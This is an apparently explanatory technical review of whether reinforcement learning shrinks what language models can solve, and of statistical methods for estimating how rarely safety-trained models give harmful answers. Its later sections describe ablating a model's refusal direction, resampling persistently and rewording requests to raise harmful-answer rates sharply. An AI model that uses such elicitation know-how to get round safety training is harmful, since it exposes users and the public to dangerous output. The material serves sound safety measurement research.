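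Even the ProRL models could still solve over 93% of the questions that their starting model could solve. Training mostly helped them solve those questions in fewer attempts. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

On some other puzzles, ProRL did better than its starting model with one attempt but worse with 1,024. When asked for the total number of legs in a group of animals, ProRL solved 28% of the questions in one attempt and the starting model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved only 30% and the starting model 40%. ProRL had reached 30% by its second attempt and solved no new questions after that. On questions about family relationships, ProRL led by 84% to 14% with one attempt and trailed by 88% to 100% with 1,024.

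### Tasks on which the gain lasts

ProRL, or prolonged reinforcement learning, is a training recipe developed mostly by NVIDIA researchers, who claimed in 2025 that training for long enough expands what a model can solve, particularly in subjects where the starting model is weak. It combines GRPO with a KL penalty and periodically replaces the reference model so that the penalty doesn't hold the model to its starting point. Several of the researchers also co-wrote Wu and colleagues' paper, which is on the other side of this dispute.

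The best evidence for the claim comes from puzzles in Reasoning Gym, a collection on which ProRL had trained. The totals in the table above leave these puzzles out, so they understate what ProRL gained. On three of the puzzles, it was still ahead at the largest number of attempts:

| Puzzle | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional pattern completion (arc_1d) | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
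| Planning moves for boxes (boxnet) | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Colouring a graph of 20 points | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |

ProRL's lead in graph colouring would probably disappear with more attempts, because the starting model rose from 41% to 90% over the last two doublings of the number of attempts. Its lead in box planning looks more durable, because doubling the attempts from 8,192 to 16,384 raised the starting model by 1.3 points and ProRL by 1.7.

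When a model is given too few attempts, a solution kept from the starting model can look new. On a dice puzzle, the starting model had solved 48% of the questions at 1,024 attempts and ProRL had solved all of them, so about half would have counted as gained. At 8,192 attempts, the starting model had solved them all too.

Wu and colleagues suggest that lasting gains come from combining skills that the starting model has but uses unreliably. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises that rate to 95%, the model succeeds about once in three attempts, even though it has learned no new steps.

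The gains could also come from the model learning to write answers in the form the checker accepts. Wu and colleagues found many formatting failures in the starting model and changed the prompts and the answer checker to allow for them. The gains in the table remain after those changes, although some formatting errors may have been missed.

Other evidence for expansion is inconclusive because it covers too few attempts. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their starting models up to 16 attempts, the most tested. ProRL was also far ahead at 16 attempts on the leg-counting puzzle, but fell behind with more attempts.

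Longer training has not clearly increased gains relative to losses either. The second version of ProRL gained 12 more questions than the first but also lost 12 more. Wu and colleagues also tracked a set of olympiad problems over 300 steps of a separate run, which trained the same starting model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Gained questions fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at the end, while lost questions rose from 22 to 61.

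### Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems

To test whether the losses come from reinforcement learning in particular, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning on example solutions and once with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. They then drew 256 answers per question.

| Test | Supervised: gained | Supervised: lost | DAPO: gained | DAPO: lost |
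|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |

On Minerva, the model trained with DAPO scored higher than the supervised fine-tuned model with one attempt per problem (40.8% against 36.0%) but lower with 256 (55.2% against 66.9%). The base model scored 63.2% with 256 attempts, so supervised fine-tuning had widened the range of problems the model could solve and DAPO had narrowed it. The pattern was less clear on smaller sets. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the DAPO model solved one more problem than either the base model or the supervised one.

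Supervised fine-tuning probably loses few solutions because its training objective does little to lower the probability of outputs that are already rare. The gains probably come from the example solutions, which can show a model methods it would almost never have sampled, whereas DAPO can reinforce only what the model produces. Wu and colleagues don't say who wrote the examples. If a stronger model did, the comparison tests the value of that model's solutions as much as the difference between the two objectives. Yue and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts.

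### Did the lost solutions become less likely?

Counting successes shows that a model stopped finding an answer, but not how the probability of a particular solution changed. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, is the usual measure of that probability. A perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is one half, and a higher perplexity means that the text is less likely per token.

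Wu and colleagues computed the perplexity of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ProRL and its starting model. For questions that ProRL had lost, perplexity rose in every comparison. For Sonnet 4's solutions to lost AIME 2024 questions, it rose from 1.70 under the starting model to 2.12 under ProRL, which makes a 1,000-token text about $10^{96}$ times less likely. For the olympiad questions that ProRL had gained, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38 for Sonnet 4's solutions and from 1.41 to 1.28 for DeepSeek-R1's.

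These results agree with the counts, but they are weaker evidence than they look because the texts came from other models, and ProRL's starting model might have solved the lost questions in different words. Perplexity also rose on questions that neither model ever solved, from 8.76 to 14.91 for Sonnet 4's texts on AIME 2024. Wu and colleagues give no figures for preserved questions. If perplexity rose there too, the cause could be a general change in ProRL's writing style rather than the loss of particular solutions.

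Yue and colleagues ran the opposite check, measuring how likely the trained model's answers were under the base model. These answers had low perplexity, similar to that of the base model's own more typical answers. Training had favoured solutions that were already fairly probable, at least for the two problems tested, with 16 answers from each model.

### Why rare correct answers disappear

The probability of a correct answer can fall during training, even though the answer earns a reward whenever it is sampled. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026) offers an explanation for what Zhou calls pass@k inversion. It focuses on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves less than 10% of the time but has a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts, so its success rate on them is between about 0.2% and 10%.

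GRPO typically samples a small group of answers to each problem, such as eight. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of such groups contain no correct answer. Every reward then equals the group's average, so the group contributes nothing to the reward-based update. Updates from other problems tend to raise the probability of answers that are already likely, which for this problem are wrong. If the correct answer becomes much rarer before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it, later groups are even less likely to contain it.

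This explanation fits the finding that higher temperatures do not restore the lost solutions. If it is right, larger groups should also help. Yue and colleagues saw a slight improvement in pass@128 when they raised the group size from 8 to 32. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by ProRL's developers, raised it from 16 to 512. An answer with a probability of 1% is absent from 85% of groups of 16, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512.

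Liu and colleagues analysed one training step in a simplified model where each answer is a single token. Rewarding the correct tokens in the sample and penalising the wrong ones can only raise the total probability of correct tokens. Tokens outside the sample add a further term that can be positive or negative, and the expected contribution of a token with probability $p$ to that term is proportional to

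$$p^2(1-p)^N$$

where $N$ is the group size. The term shrinks as $N$ grows. In simulations with 10,000 correct tokens out of 128,000, small groups made some correct tokens less likely, while the largest groups raised all of them.

Their experiment with a real model supports part of this. ProRL had stopped improving after 3,000 steps, and training with groups of 16 sampled answers raised its mathematics score only from 61.7 to 62.0 over another 535 steps. With groups of 512, it reached 63.0 in 191 steps, though these took about 30% more computing time than the 535. The statistical comparison of the two methods used single-attempt accuracy, which cannot show whether the model regained the ability to solve questions it had lost. Even with 512 samples, an answer with a probability of $10^{-4}$ would be absent from 95% of groups.

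Zhou tested his account by changing how the model trains on risky problems. When eight samples from the base model contained no correct answer to a problem, he replaced the reward for that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. On olympiad problems, average pass@256 over three runs rose from 68.3% with ordinary GRPO to 73.0%, compared with 69.1% for the base model.

These numbers may be unreliable. Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems but only 201 problems overall, which is impossible if both figures count the same thing. His scores for the base model and one GRPO run also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on two tests, at both 1 and 256 attempts, even though he describes a longer run with larger batches. He doesn't explain either problem. The argument about empty groups depends only on arithmetic, so it holds without the experiment,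 but it is unclear how much of the observed loss it explains.

### What a lost question can mean

A lost question may still be solvable, because no successes in $n$ attempts only puts an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the success probability. Suppose training reduces a success rate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model has a 98% chance of solving the question at least once and the trained model only 34%, so this tenfold drop would usually be recorded as a complete loss.

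Sampling settings may also account for some losses. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, as did Wu and colleagues. If training makes a token that a solution needs so unlikely that top-p excludes it, the solution never appears, however many answers the researchers draw. This could be why ProRL's score on leg counting stayed at 30%.

Lucky guesses distort the comparison in the other direction, by making the starting model look more capable than it is. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would be right about once in a thousand tries, and almost certainly at least once in 8,192. A model whose answers vary more is more likely to guess correctly at least once. Across five mathematics tests, Wu and colleagues found that the entropy of ProRL's final answers was 0.66 nats, about half the 1.30 of its starting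 model. Some of the mathematics questions that ProRL "lost" may therefore be ones that its starting model had only guessed.

Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On a set of school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed easily guessed problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing was therefore uncommon in these samples, but they had at most 1,024 answers per problem, far fewer than the 8,192 in the later study. Coding tasks give clearer evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. On three sets of these tasks, the first version of ProRL lost 37 questions and gained 16, so guessing can't explain all of the losses.

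All these results concern correct answers from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Correct answers can vanish during training even though they are rewarded every time they appear. Safety training penalises harmful responses when they appear, so it should make them rarer still, as long as training samples them. None of these studies measured this effect, which would require repeatedly sampling responses to requests that the model normally refuses.

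## Measuring how often one prompt produces a rare behaviour

Safety training makes harmful answers less likely, but repeated sampling still produces many of them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. They sent each model 313 such requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any tricks for getting round a refusal. For each request, they took one answer by greedy decoding and 10,000 samples at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. A small language model fine-tuned as a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful.

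| Model | Requests answered harmfully, greedy | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

### How more samples can reverse a safety ranking

The last column is a pass@k score with $k = 10{,}000$, counting a harmful answer as a success. Two models' curves can therefore cross as $k$ increases, as they do for mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more requests after 1,000 samples.

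Suppose that for 2% of requests, model A always answers harmfully, and that for 70% of requests, model B answers harmfully one time in a thousand. Neither model ever answers the remaining requests harmfully. If a model fails on a request when at least one of its sampled answers is harmful, then with one sample per request, A fails on 2% of requests and B on 0.07%. B's failure rate exceeds A's from about 29 samples per request, and with 10,000 samples B fails on 70% of requests while A still fails on 2%.

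Which model is safer depends on how people use it. A gives almost 30 times as many harmful answers as B if everyone asks once, but B is far worse if someone keeps asking until it answers. The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore the share of requests that a very persistent user could get answered, not how often the model answers harmfully.

### Errors by the judge

With 10,000 samples per request, even a very accurate judge can make a harmless model look harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, a model that never answers harmfully has a 63% chance of at least one flagged answer per request, which is almost exactly the result for Qwen2.5-7B.

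The judge can't have been that inaccurate on every model, because it flagged at least one Olmo-3-7B answer for only 17.9% of the requests. If its errors were equally likely on every request, its false-positive rate on Olmo's answers was at most about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. At the same rate, false positives would account for 18% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, far short of 74%.

A judge's error rate may differ between models, because a judge is more likely to misread an answer that adds warnings and then offers vague information than a one-sentence refusal. Angell and colleagues print one answer from Llama-3.1-8B that scored 0.75 and opens by offering only general information and warning that the act is illegal. They acknowledge that such judges are fallible but report no false-positive rate and no check by human readers. Reading the flagged answers to Llama's roughly 230 affected requests would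 show how many were harmful.

Judge errors also distort the estimated probability for a single request. If the true probability is $p$, the judge catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, then the measured probability is

$$sp + f(1 - p)$$

With $p = 10^{-5}$, $s = 1$ and $f = 10^{-4}$, this comes to $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, eleven times the true value. Taking more samples makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

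### What plain sampling costs

The number of harmful answers in $n$ independent samples averages $np$, and for small $p$ its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{np}$. The relative error of the estimate, meaning its standard error divided by $p$, is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Estimating a probability with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 harmful answers. At $p = 10^{-4}$, that takes a million samples for one request, or 313 million for the whole benchmark. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probability of $10^{-9}$ would require about $10^{11}$ samples.

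Ten thousand samples are enough to find many rare answers but not to measure their probability precisely. If ten of the samples are harmful, the true probability of a harmful answer could plausibly be from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lowers this cost by drawing answers from another model that shows the behaviour more often, then correcting for the difference. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of answer $x$ under the model being tested, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the judge flags the answer and 0 otherwise. The probability of a flagged answer is

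$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x)$$

Let $Q$ be the other model, known as the proposal. If $Q(x)$ is above zero for every flagged answer that $P$ can produce, each term can be multiplied and divided by it:

$$p = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)$$

This is an average over answers drawn from $Q$, where each flagged answer counts as its weight $P(x)/Q(x)$ instead of 1. With $n$ answers sampled from $Q$, the estimate is

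$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

A tester needs the probability of each sampled answer under both models to compute the weights. Suppose a model can give only three answers, a refusal and two harmful ones, and the tester can choose between two proposals.

| | Refusal | Harmful answer A | Harmful answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.9999 | 0.00008 | 0.00002 |
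| Good proposal | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weight under the good proposal | not needed | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Poor proposal | 0.5 | 0.4999 | 0.0001 |
| Weight under the poor proposal | not needed | 0.00016 | 0.2 |

The true probability of a harmful answer is $10^{-4}$. In 100 samples from the good proposal, about 50 are harmful and each has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.0002 / 100 = 10^{-4}$. The relative error is 10%, and plain sampling would need a million samples to match it.

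### When the proposal misses part of the behaviour

The poor proposal also produces harmful answers half the time, but almost all of them are A. In 99% of batches of 100 samples, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.00008, which is 20% too low. In the remaining 1%, a single B adds 0.002, which raises the estimate to about 21 times the true value. The estimates are still correct on average, but reducing the relative error to 10% now takes about 40,000 samples.

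Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2(P_h\|Q_h)}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the proposal's probability of showing the behaviour, and $P_h$ and $Q_h$ are the two models' distributions restricted to answers that show it. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(P_h\|Q_h) = \sum_x P_h(x)^2/Q_h(x) - 1$, is zero when the two distributions match. The terms in brackets are 1 and 0 for the good proposal, and 1 and about 399 for the poor one.

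If the proposal gave B a probability of exactly zero, the estimate would settle at 0.00008 no matter how many samples the tester drew. With an unmasked language model, this can happen only if truncation, such as top-p, removes tokens that the tested model would use.

Testers often check for poor coverage with the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of sample $i$. It falls when a few samples have most of the total weight, but it can be high even when coverage is poor. In the 99% of batches where the poor proposal never produces B, every harmful answer has the same weight, so the effective sample size of those answers is as high as possible. Yang and colleagues warn that the measured value can stay high even when the divergence is arbitrarily large.

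### An unsafe version of the model as the proposal

The ideal proposal would be the tested model restricted to flagged answers, $Q^*(x) = P(x)h(x)/p$. Every weight would then equal $p$, so a single sample would give $p$ exactly. We can't build this proposal directly because its formula includes $p$, which is unknown.

Angell and colleagues approximate it by altering the tested model. They identify a direction in the network's internal activations that is linked to refusing, and partly remove it while the model writes, so that the model refuses less often. A stronger alteration makes harmful answers more common, but also makes the text less like what the tested model would have written. Small differences between the two models' probabilities multiply over a long answer. If the tested model gives each of 100 tokens 1.1 times the probability that the altered model does, the weight is almost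 14,000.

Two techniques limit the weights. The first mixes the altered model with a share $\alpha$ of the tested model at each token, so that no token can contribute a factor above $1/\alpha$. The second uses this mixture for only the first few tokens and has the tested model finish the answer, so that every later token contributes a factor of exactly 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a switch after ten tokens, no weight can exceed 1,024. An early switch works best if the opening of an answer largely determines whether the model refuses.

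To choose the strength of the alteration, the mixing share and the switching point, they sample answers under randomly chosen settings for 10% of the requests. They then pick the combination that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,h(x_i)\log Q(x_i)$$

where $k$ is the number of sampled answers. Up to constants, this estimates the forward KL from the ideal proposal to the candidate. The objective is therefore mass-covering, which suits the task because leaving out a kind of harmful answer is the most damaging error. But the estimate includes only answers that at least one setting produced, so it cannot penalise a proposal for missing an answer that never appeared in the samples.

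Importance sampling with one proposal distribution for all the requests to a given model matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, it could estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$ with 500 samples. In tests on flattery and invented facts, it was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

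Matching the estimate from 10,000 plain samples is a modest standard at low probabilities, because that estimate has a relative error of about 100% at $p = 10^{-4}$. If the saving is the same at higher precision, reducing the error to 10% would still take 50,000 to 100,000 samples. The comparison for individual requests also excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and these probably include the rarest cases.

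The agreement is also weak evidence that the judge was not just flagging ordinary refusals by chance. If it had been, a proposal that seldom refuses would have produced few refusals to flag, so its estimates would usually have been lower than those from plain sampling, and for most requests they were not. The agreement doesn't rule out errors on vague answers that only look harmful, because the proposal would produce more of those too.

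### Reallocating samples while the model writes

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that draws every token from the tested model, so it needs no separate proposal distribution. The method pauses generation at intervals and sorts the unfinished answers into groups. It then copies answers from small, promising groups and discards some from crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

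Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look likely to become harmful. The method might continue 50 copies of those two, each with a weight of 0.0004, and 50 of the others, each with a weight of 0.0196. If five of the first 50 become harmful and none of the second 50 do, the estimate is $5 \times 0.0004 = 0.002$. The estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it noisier.

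They compared two versions of this method with their own run of the method from Angell and colleagues, using three requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the version that groups answers first by the model's internal activations and later by the judge's score. The errors are for the average of five runs with 1,024 samples each. The last column uses the binomial formula to give one standard error for plain sampling with the same total number of samples.

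| Type of request | Probability from 10,000 plain samples | Unsafe proposal | Weighted ensemble | Plain sampling, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 30.9% | 13.9% | 9% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 43.8% | 15.8% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 128.8% | 25.6% | 28% |

These requests are too easy to show much benefit from either method, since plain sampling should do about as well or better. The comparison may also be unfair to the unsafe proposal, which hardly amplified the behaviour. On the disinformation request, 2.34% of its answers were harmful, compared with 2.59% of the tested model's. An older method, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), found no harmful answers to the request about illegal goods.

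A test with a small story-writing model used a much rarer event, toxic text with a probability of about $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. The best versions of the weighted ensemble needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. Averaged over 40 runs, their estimates were within 1% to 4% of the reference value, while those from the unsafe proposal were off by 35%. But the reference value comes from only about 13 toxic texts in a million samples, so it is uncertain by about 28%.

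The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of the behaviour changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true probability from about $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$, and re-estimated the probability from the old samples. The unsafe proposal's error grew from 3% to 58% because the proposal had been built to find only the more toxic texts. The error of the two steadiest versions of the weighted ensemble stayed below 4% at every threshold.

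### Estimates for much rarer outputs

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrowed a method from statistical physics. It takes a finished text, cuts it at some point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours extreme scores. The texts then follow the distribution

$$P_\lambda(x) \propto P(x)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}$$

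where $\phi$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bias. This has the same form as the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, with $-\lambda\phi$ in place of $R/\beta$. Combining samples from several values of $\lambda$ and reweighting them gives the probabilities under the original model.

They tested this on a story-writing model with 8 million parameters, where the rare outputs were texts that were unusually hard to read or had unusual log-probabilities. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million plain samples, the method gave estimates for outputs orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could reach. Doubling the run length changed some of the smallest estimates by almost 100%, so they are reliable only to the right order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events whose probabilities they had checked independently, it found no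 examples of events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$.

Yang and colleagues instead fine-tune a copy of the tested model to serve as the proposal. They train it to raise a score linked to the rare event, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is reverse KL, the mode-seeking direction, even though the answers a proposal misses matter most here. They chose it because it is easier to estimate than the chi-squared divergence. Reverse KL depends mainly on answers the proposal produces often, while the largest contributions to the chi-squared divergence come from answers it hardly ever produces, which a batch of samples usually misses. The penalty makes the proposal less likely to concentrate on a few easy answers, but it cannot recover kinds of answer that the training score doesn't cover.

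Most of their tests measured the probability that a particular token $v$ appears somewhere in a text, because they could calculate that accurately without importance sampling. For each ordinary sample $y$ of $L$ tokens, they add up the model's probability of choosing $v$ at every step before it first appears:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P(v \mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}[v \text{ has not yet appeared}]$$

The required probability is the average of this sum over samples. Every sample contributes a small positive amount, even one that never contains the token, so the reference values had relative errors of only about 1% for probabilities near $10^{-9}$.

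For tokens with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, the trained proposal was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included in the comparison. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value, which is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. These results may not carry over to harmful answers, because a harmful answer can take many forms and has no equally simple score to train on.

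### The effect of rewording

All these probabilities belong to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no instruction to get round refusals. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the original wording and the most harmful of its 25 paraphrases gave these estimates:

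| Model | Original wording | Most harmful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.45 |

Such small figures for the original wording are hard to trust, because 10,000 plain samples are too few to check them and a proposal with poor coverage usually gives an estimate that is too low. The true ratios may therefore be less extreme. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates also exaggerates the effect.

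Angell and colleagues confirmed by plain sampling that the effect is large. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

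Some paraphrases changed more than the wording. One request about getting a refund said that the user wanted to "trick" a shop, but its paraphrase left this out. Angell and colleagues describe the paraphrases as generally equivalent in meaning, but a model may reasonably treat a request differently when it no longer mentions deception.

A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be far from the average across the wordings people actually use. If 24 of 25 equally common wordings each produce the behaviour with probability $10^{-6}$ and the other does so with probability 0.19, the average is 0.0076. A tester who tried only one of the 24 would underestimate that average by a factor of 7,600.

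## Measuring rare behaviours across many prompts and at deployment scale

The frequency of a behaviour across prompts is its average elicitation probability over a prompt distribution, so it can't be interpreted without knowing which prompts it covers. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 show how much the choice of prompts matters. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's rates of disallowed content on two sets of prompts. One contains "challenging prompts", which OpenAI kept because they had previously led a model to misbehave, and the other is a large sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

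| Disallowed content from GPT-5.4 | Challenging prompts | Ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% |

Violent content is two and a half times as common as sexual content on the challenging prompts, but only one-eighth as common in ordinary use. The last two categories never appeared on the challenging prompts but did appear in ordinary use, so the rate on a hand-picked set of hard prompts is not an upper limit on the rate in ordinary use.

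*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) converts a violation rate of 0.0559% from OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks into more than 500 failures per million queries. The conversion holds only for queries like those in the benchmarks, which is easy to forget when turning a test result into a number of failures.

### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

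Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem in models small enough that they could check their estimates. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial prompt distributions that draw each token independently. One distribution produces strings of random hexadecimal characters, and another uses English words at roughly their usual frequencies. They counted the behaviour as occurring when a chosen target token had the highest logit after the prompt. With greedy decoding, a given prompt then produces the token either always or never, so the behaviour is rare only because few prompts produce it.

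To find the true frequencies, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ random prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They picked up to 256 target tokens with frequencies between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. A token with frequency $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in that many prompts, so the "true" values at the bottom of the range are uncertain by about half. Each estimation method was limited to roughly $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls. Within that limit, plain sampling would find a token with frequency $10^{-7}$ in about one test out of 150.

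Two of the methods search for prompts that produce the token and correct for the search with importance sampling, here applied to prompts instead of answers. The simpler one still draws each token independently but changes its probability:

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\, e^{s_i(x_i)/T}$$

Here $p_i(x_i)$ is the original probability of token $x_i$ at position $i$, $s_i(x_i)$ is an estimate, from gradients, of how much that token raises the target's logit on average, and $T$ sets how strongly the search favours helpful tokens. This method misses combinations. If the target becomes likely only when the last two tokens of the prompt match, no single token looks helpful. The other search method therefore scores the whole prompt by the target's logit $z_t(x)$:

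$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{z_t(x)/T}$$

This distribution has the same form as the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, with the logit as the reward. Nobody can sample from it directly, so the method takes a random walk through prompts, replacing one token at a time. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes the samples follow this distribution in the long run.

The other two methods run the model on ordinary random prompts and extrapolate from its internal numbers, without searching for a prompt that produces the token. The simple baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would close. The more elaborate method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the vector from which the model computes its logits into two uncorrelated parts. It treats these parts as independent and combines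 the first part from each prompt with the second part from every prompt.

To see why recombining helps, suppose a token appears only when both parts take unusual values, each independently with probability $10^{-4}$. The token's frequency is then $10^{-8}$. A sample of 65,536 prompts contains about 6.6 unusual values of each part, but almost certainly no prompt with both. Recombining gives 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 43 have both, so the estimated frequency matches the true $10^{-8}$.

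Wu and Hilton scored each estimate $q$ of a true frequency $p$ by $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4, so the score treats false reassurance as the worse error. These are the averages over the eight distributions, where lower is better:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
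| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Searching was the most accurate method at every model size, and its lead over extrapolation grew with the number of layers. But even the best score for the largest model is no better than a method would get by underestimating every frequency by a factor of 3.8, or overestimating every one by a factor of 11. All the methods also scored better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to other tokens whose true frequencies they knew. A tester facing an unfamiliar behaviour would not have such data.

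The recombining method improved with many more samples but levelled off while still performing worse than the searches. Its main problem is therefore its assumption that the two parts are independent.

They remain interested in extrapolation because a search-based estimate fails when the search finds no prompt that triggers the behaviour. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of that hash's probability. Extrapolation might also help with training. Training a model to lower a search-based estimate amounts to training it on the failures found, which developers already do, but training it to lower an extrapolated estimate might reduce failures that nobody has found.

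Later researchers have worked on both approaches. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) cites three papers from 2026. One, by Cao and colleagues, is on better importance sampling for rare outputs, and the other two use models' internal representations to guide the estimates.

### Failures that share an input

Kim and colleagues, whom Eshra and colleagues place in the same line of work, applied the search approach to models that people use. Their prompts come from templates for school mathematics problems. Changing the names and numbers in a template gives about 100,000 versions, all equally likely under the prompt distribution. A model fails on a prompt if the most common answer among several samples (usually 4 to 24) is wrong.

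The failures were highly concentrated in versions of a problem with particular numbers. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came from versions where the ratio used 1 cup of water. The model kept converting cups into teaspoons, which the problem didn't ask for. For gpt-oss-20b, 82% of failures on another template involved the fraction 2/7.

Kim and colleagues exploit this with the cross-entropy method. They draw a batch of versions, check which ones fail, and raise the probability of the names and numbers that appear in the failures. After ten rounds, they mix the resulting proposal distribution with the original one, so that no version becomes too improbable, and compute an importance-sampling estimate. Each round moves the proposal towards minimising the forward KL divergence from the ideal proposal, the same mass-covering objective that Angell and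 colleagues use for answers.

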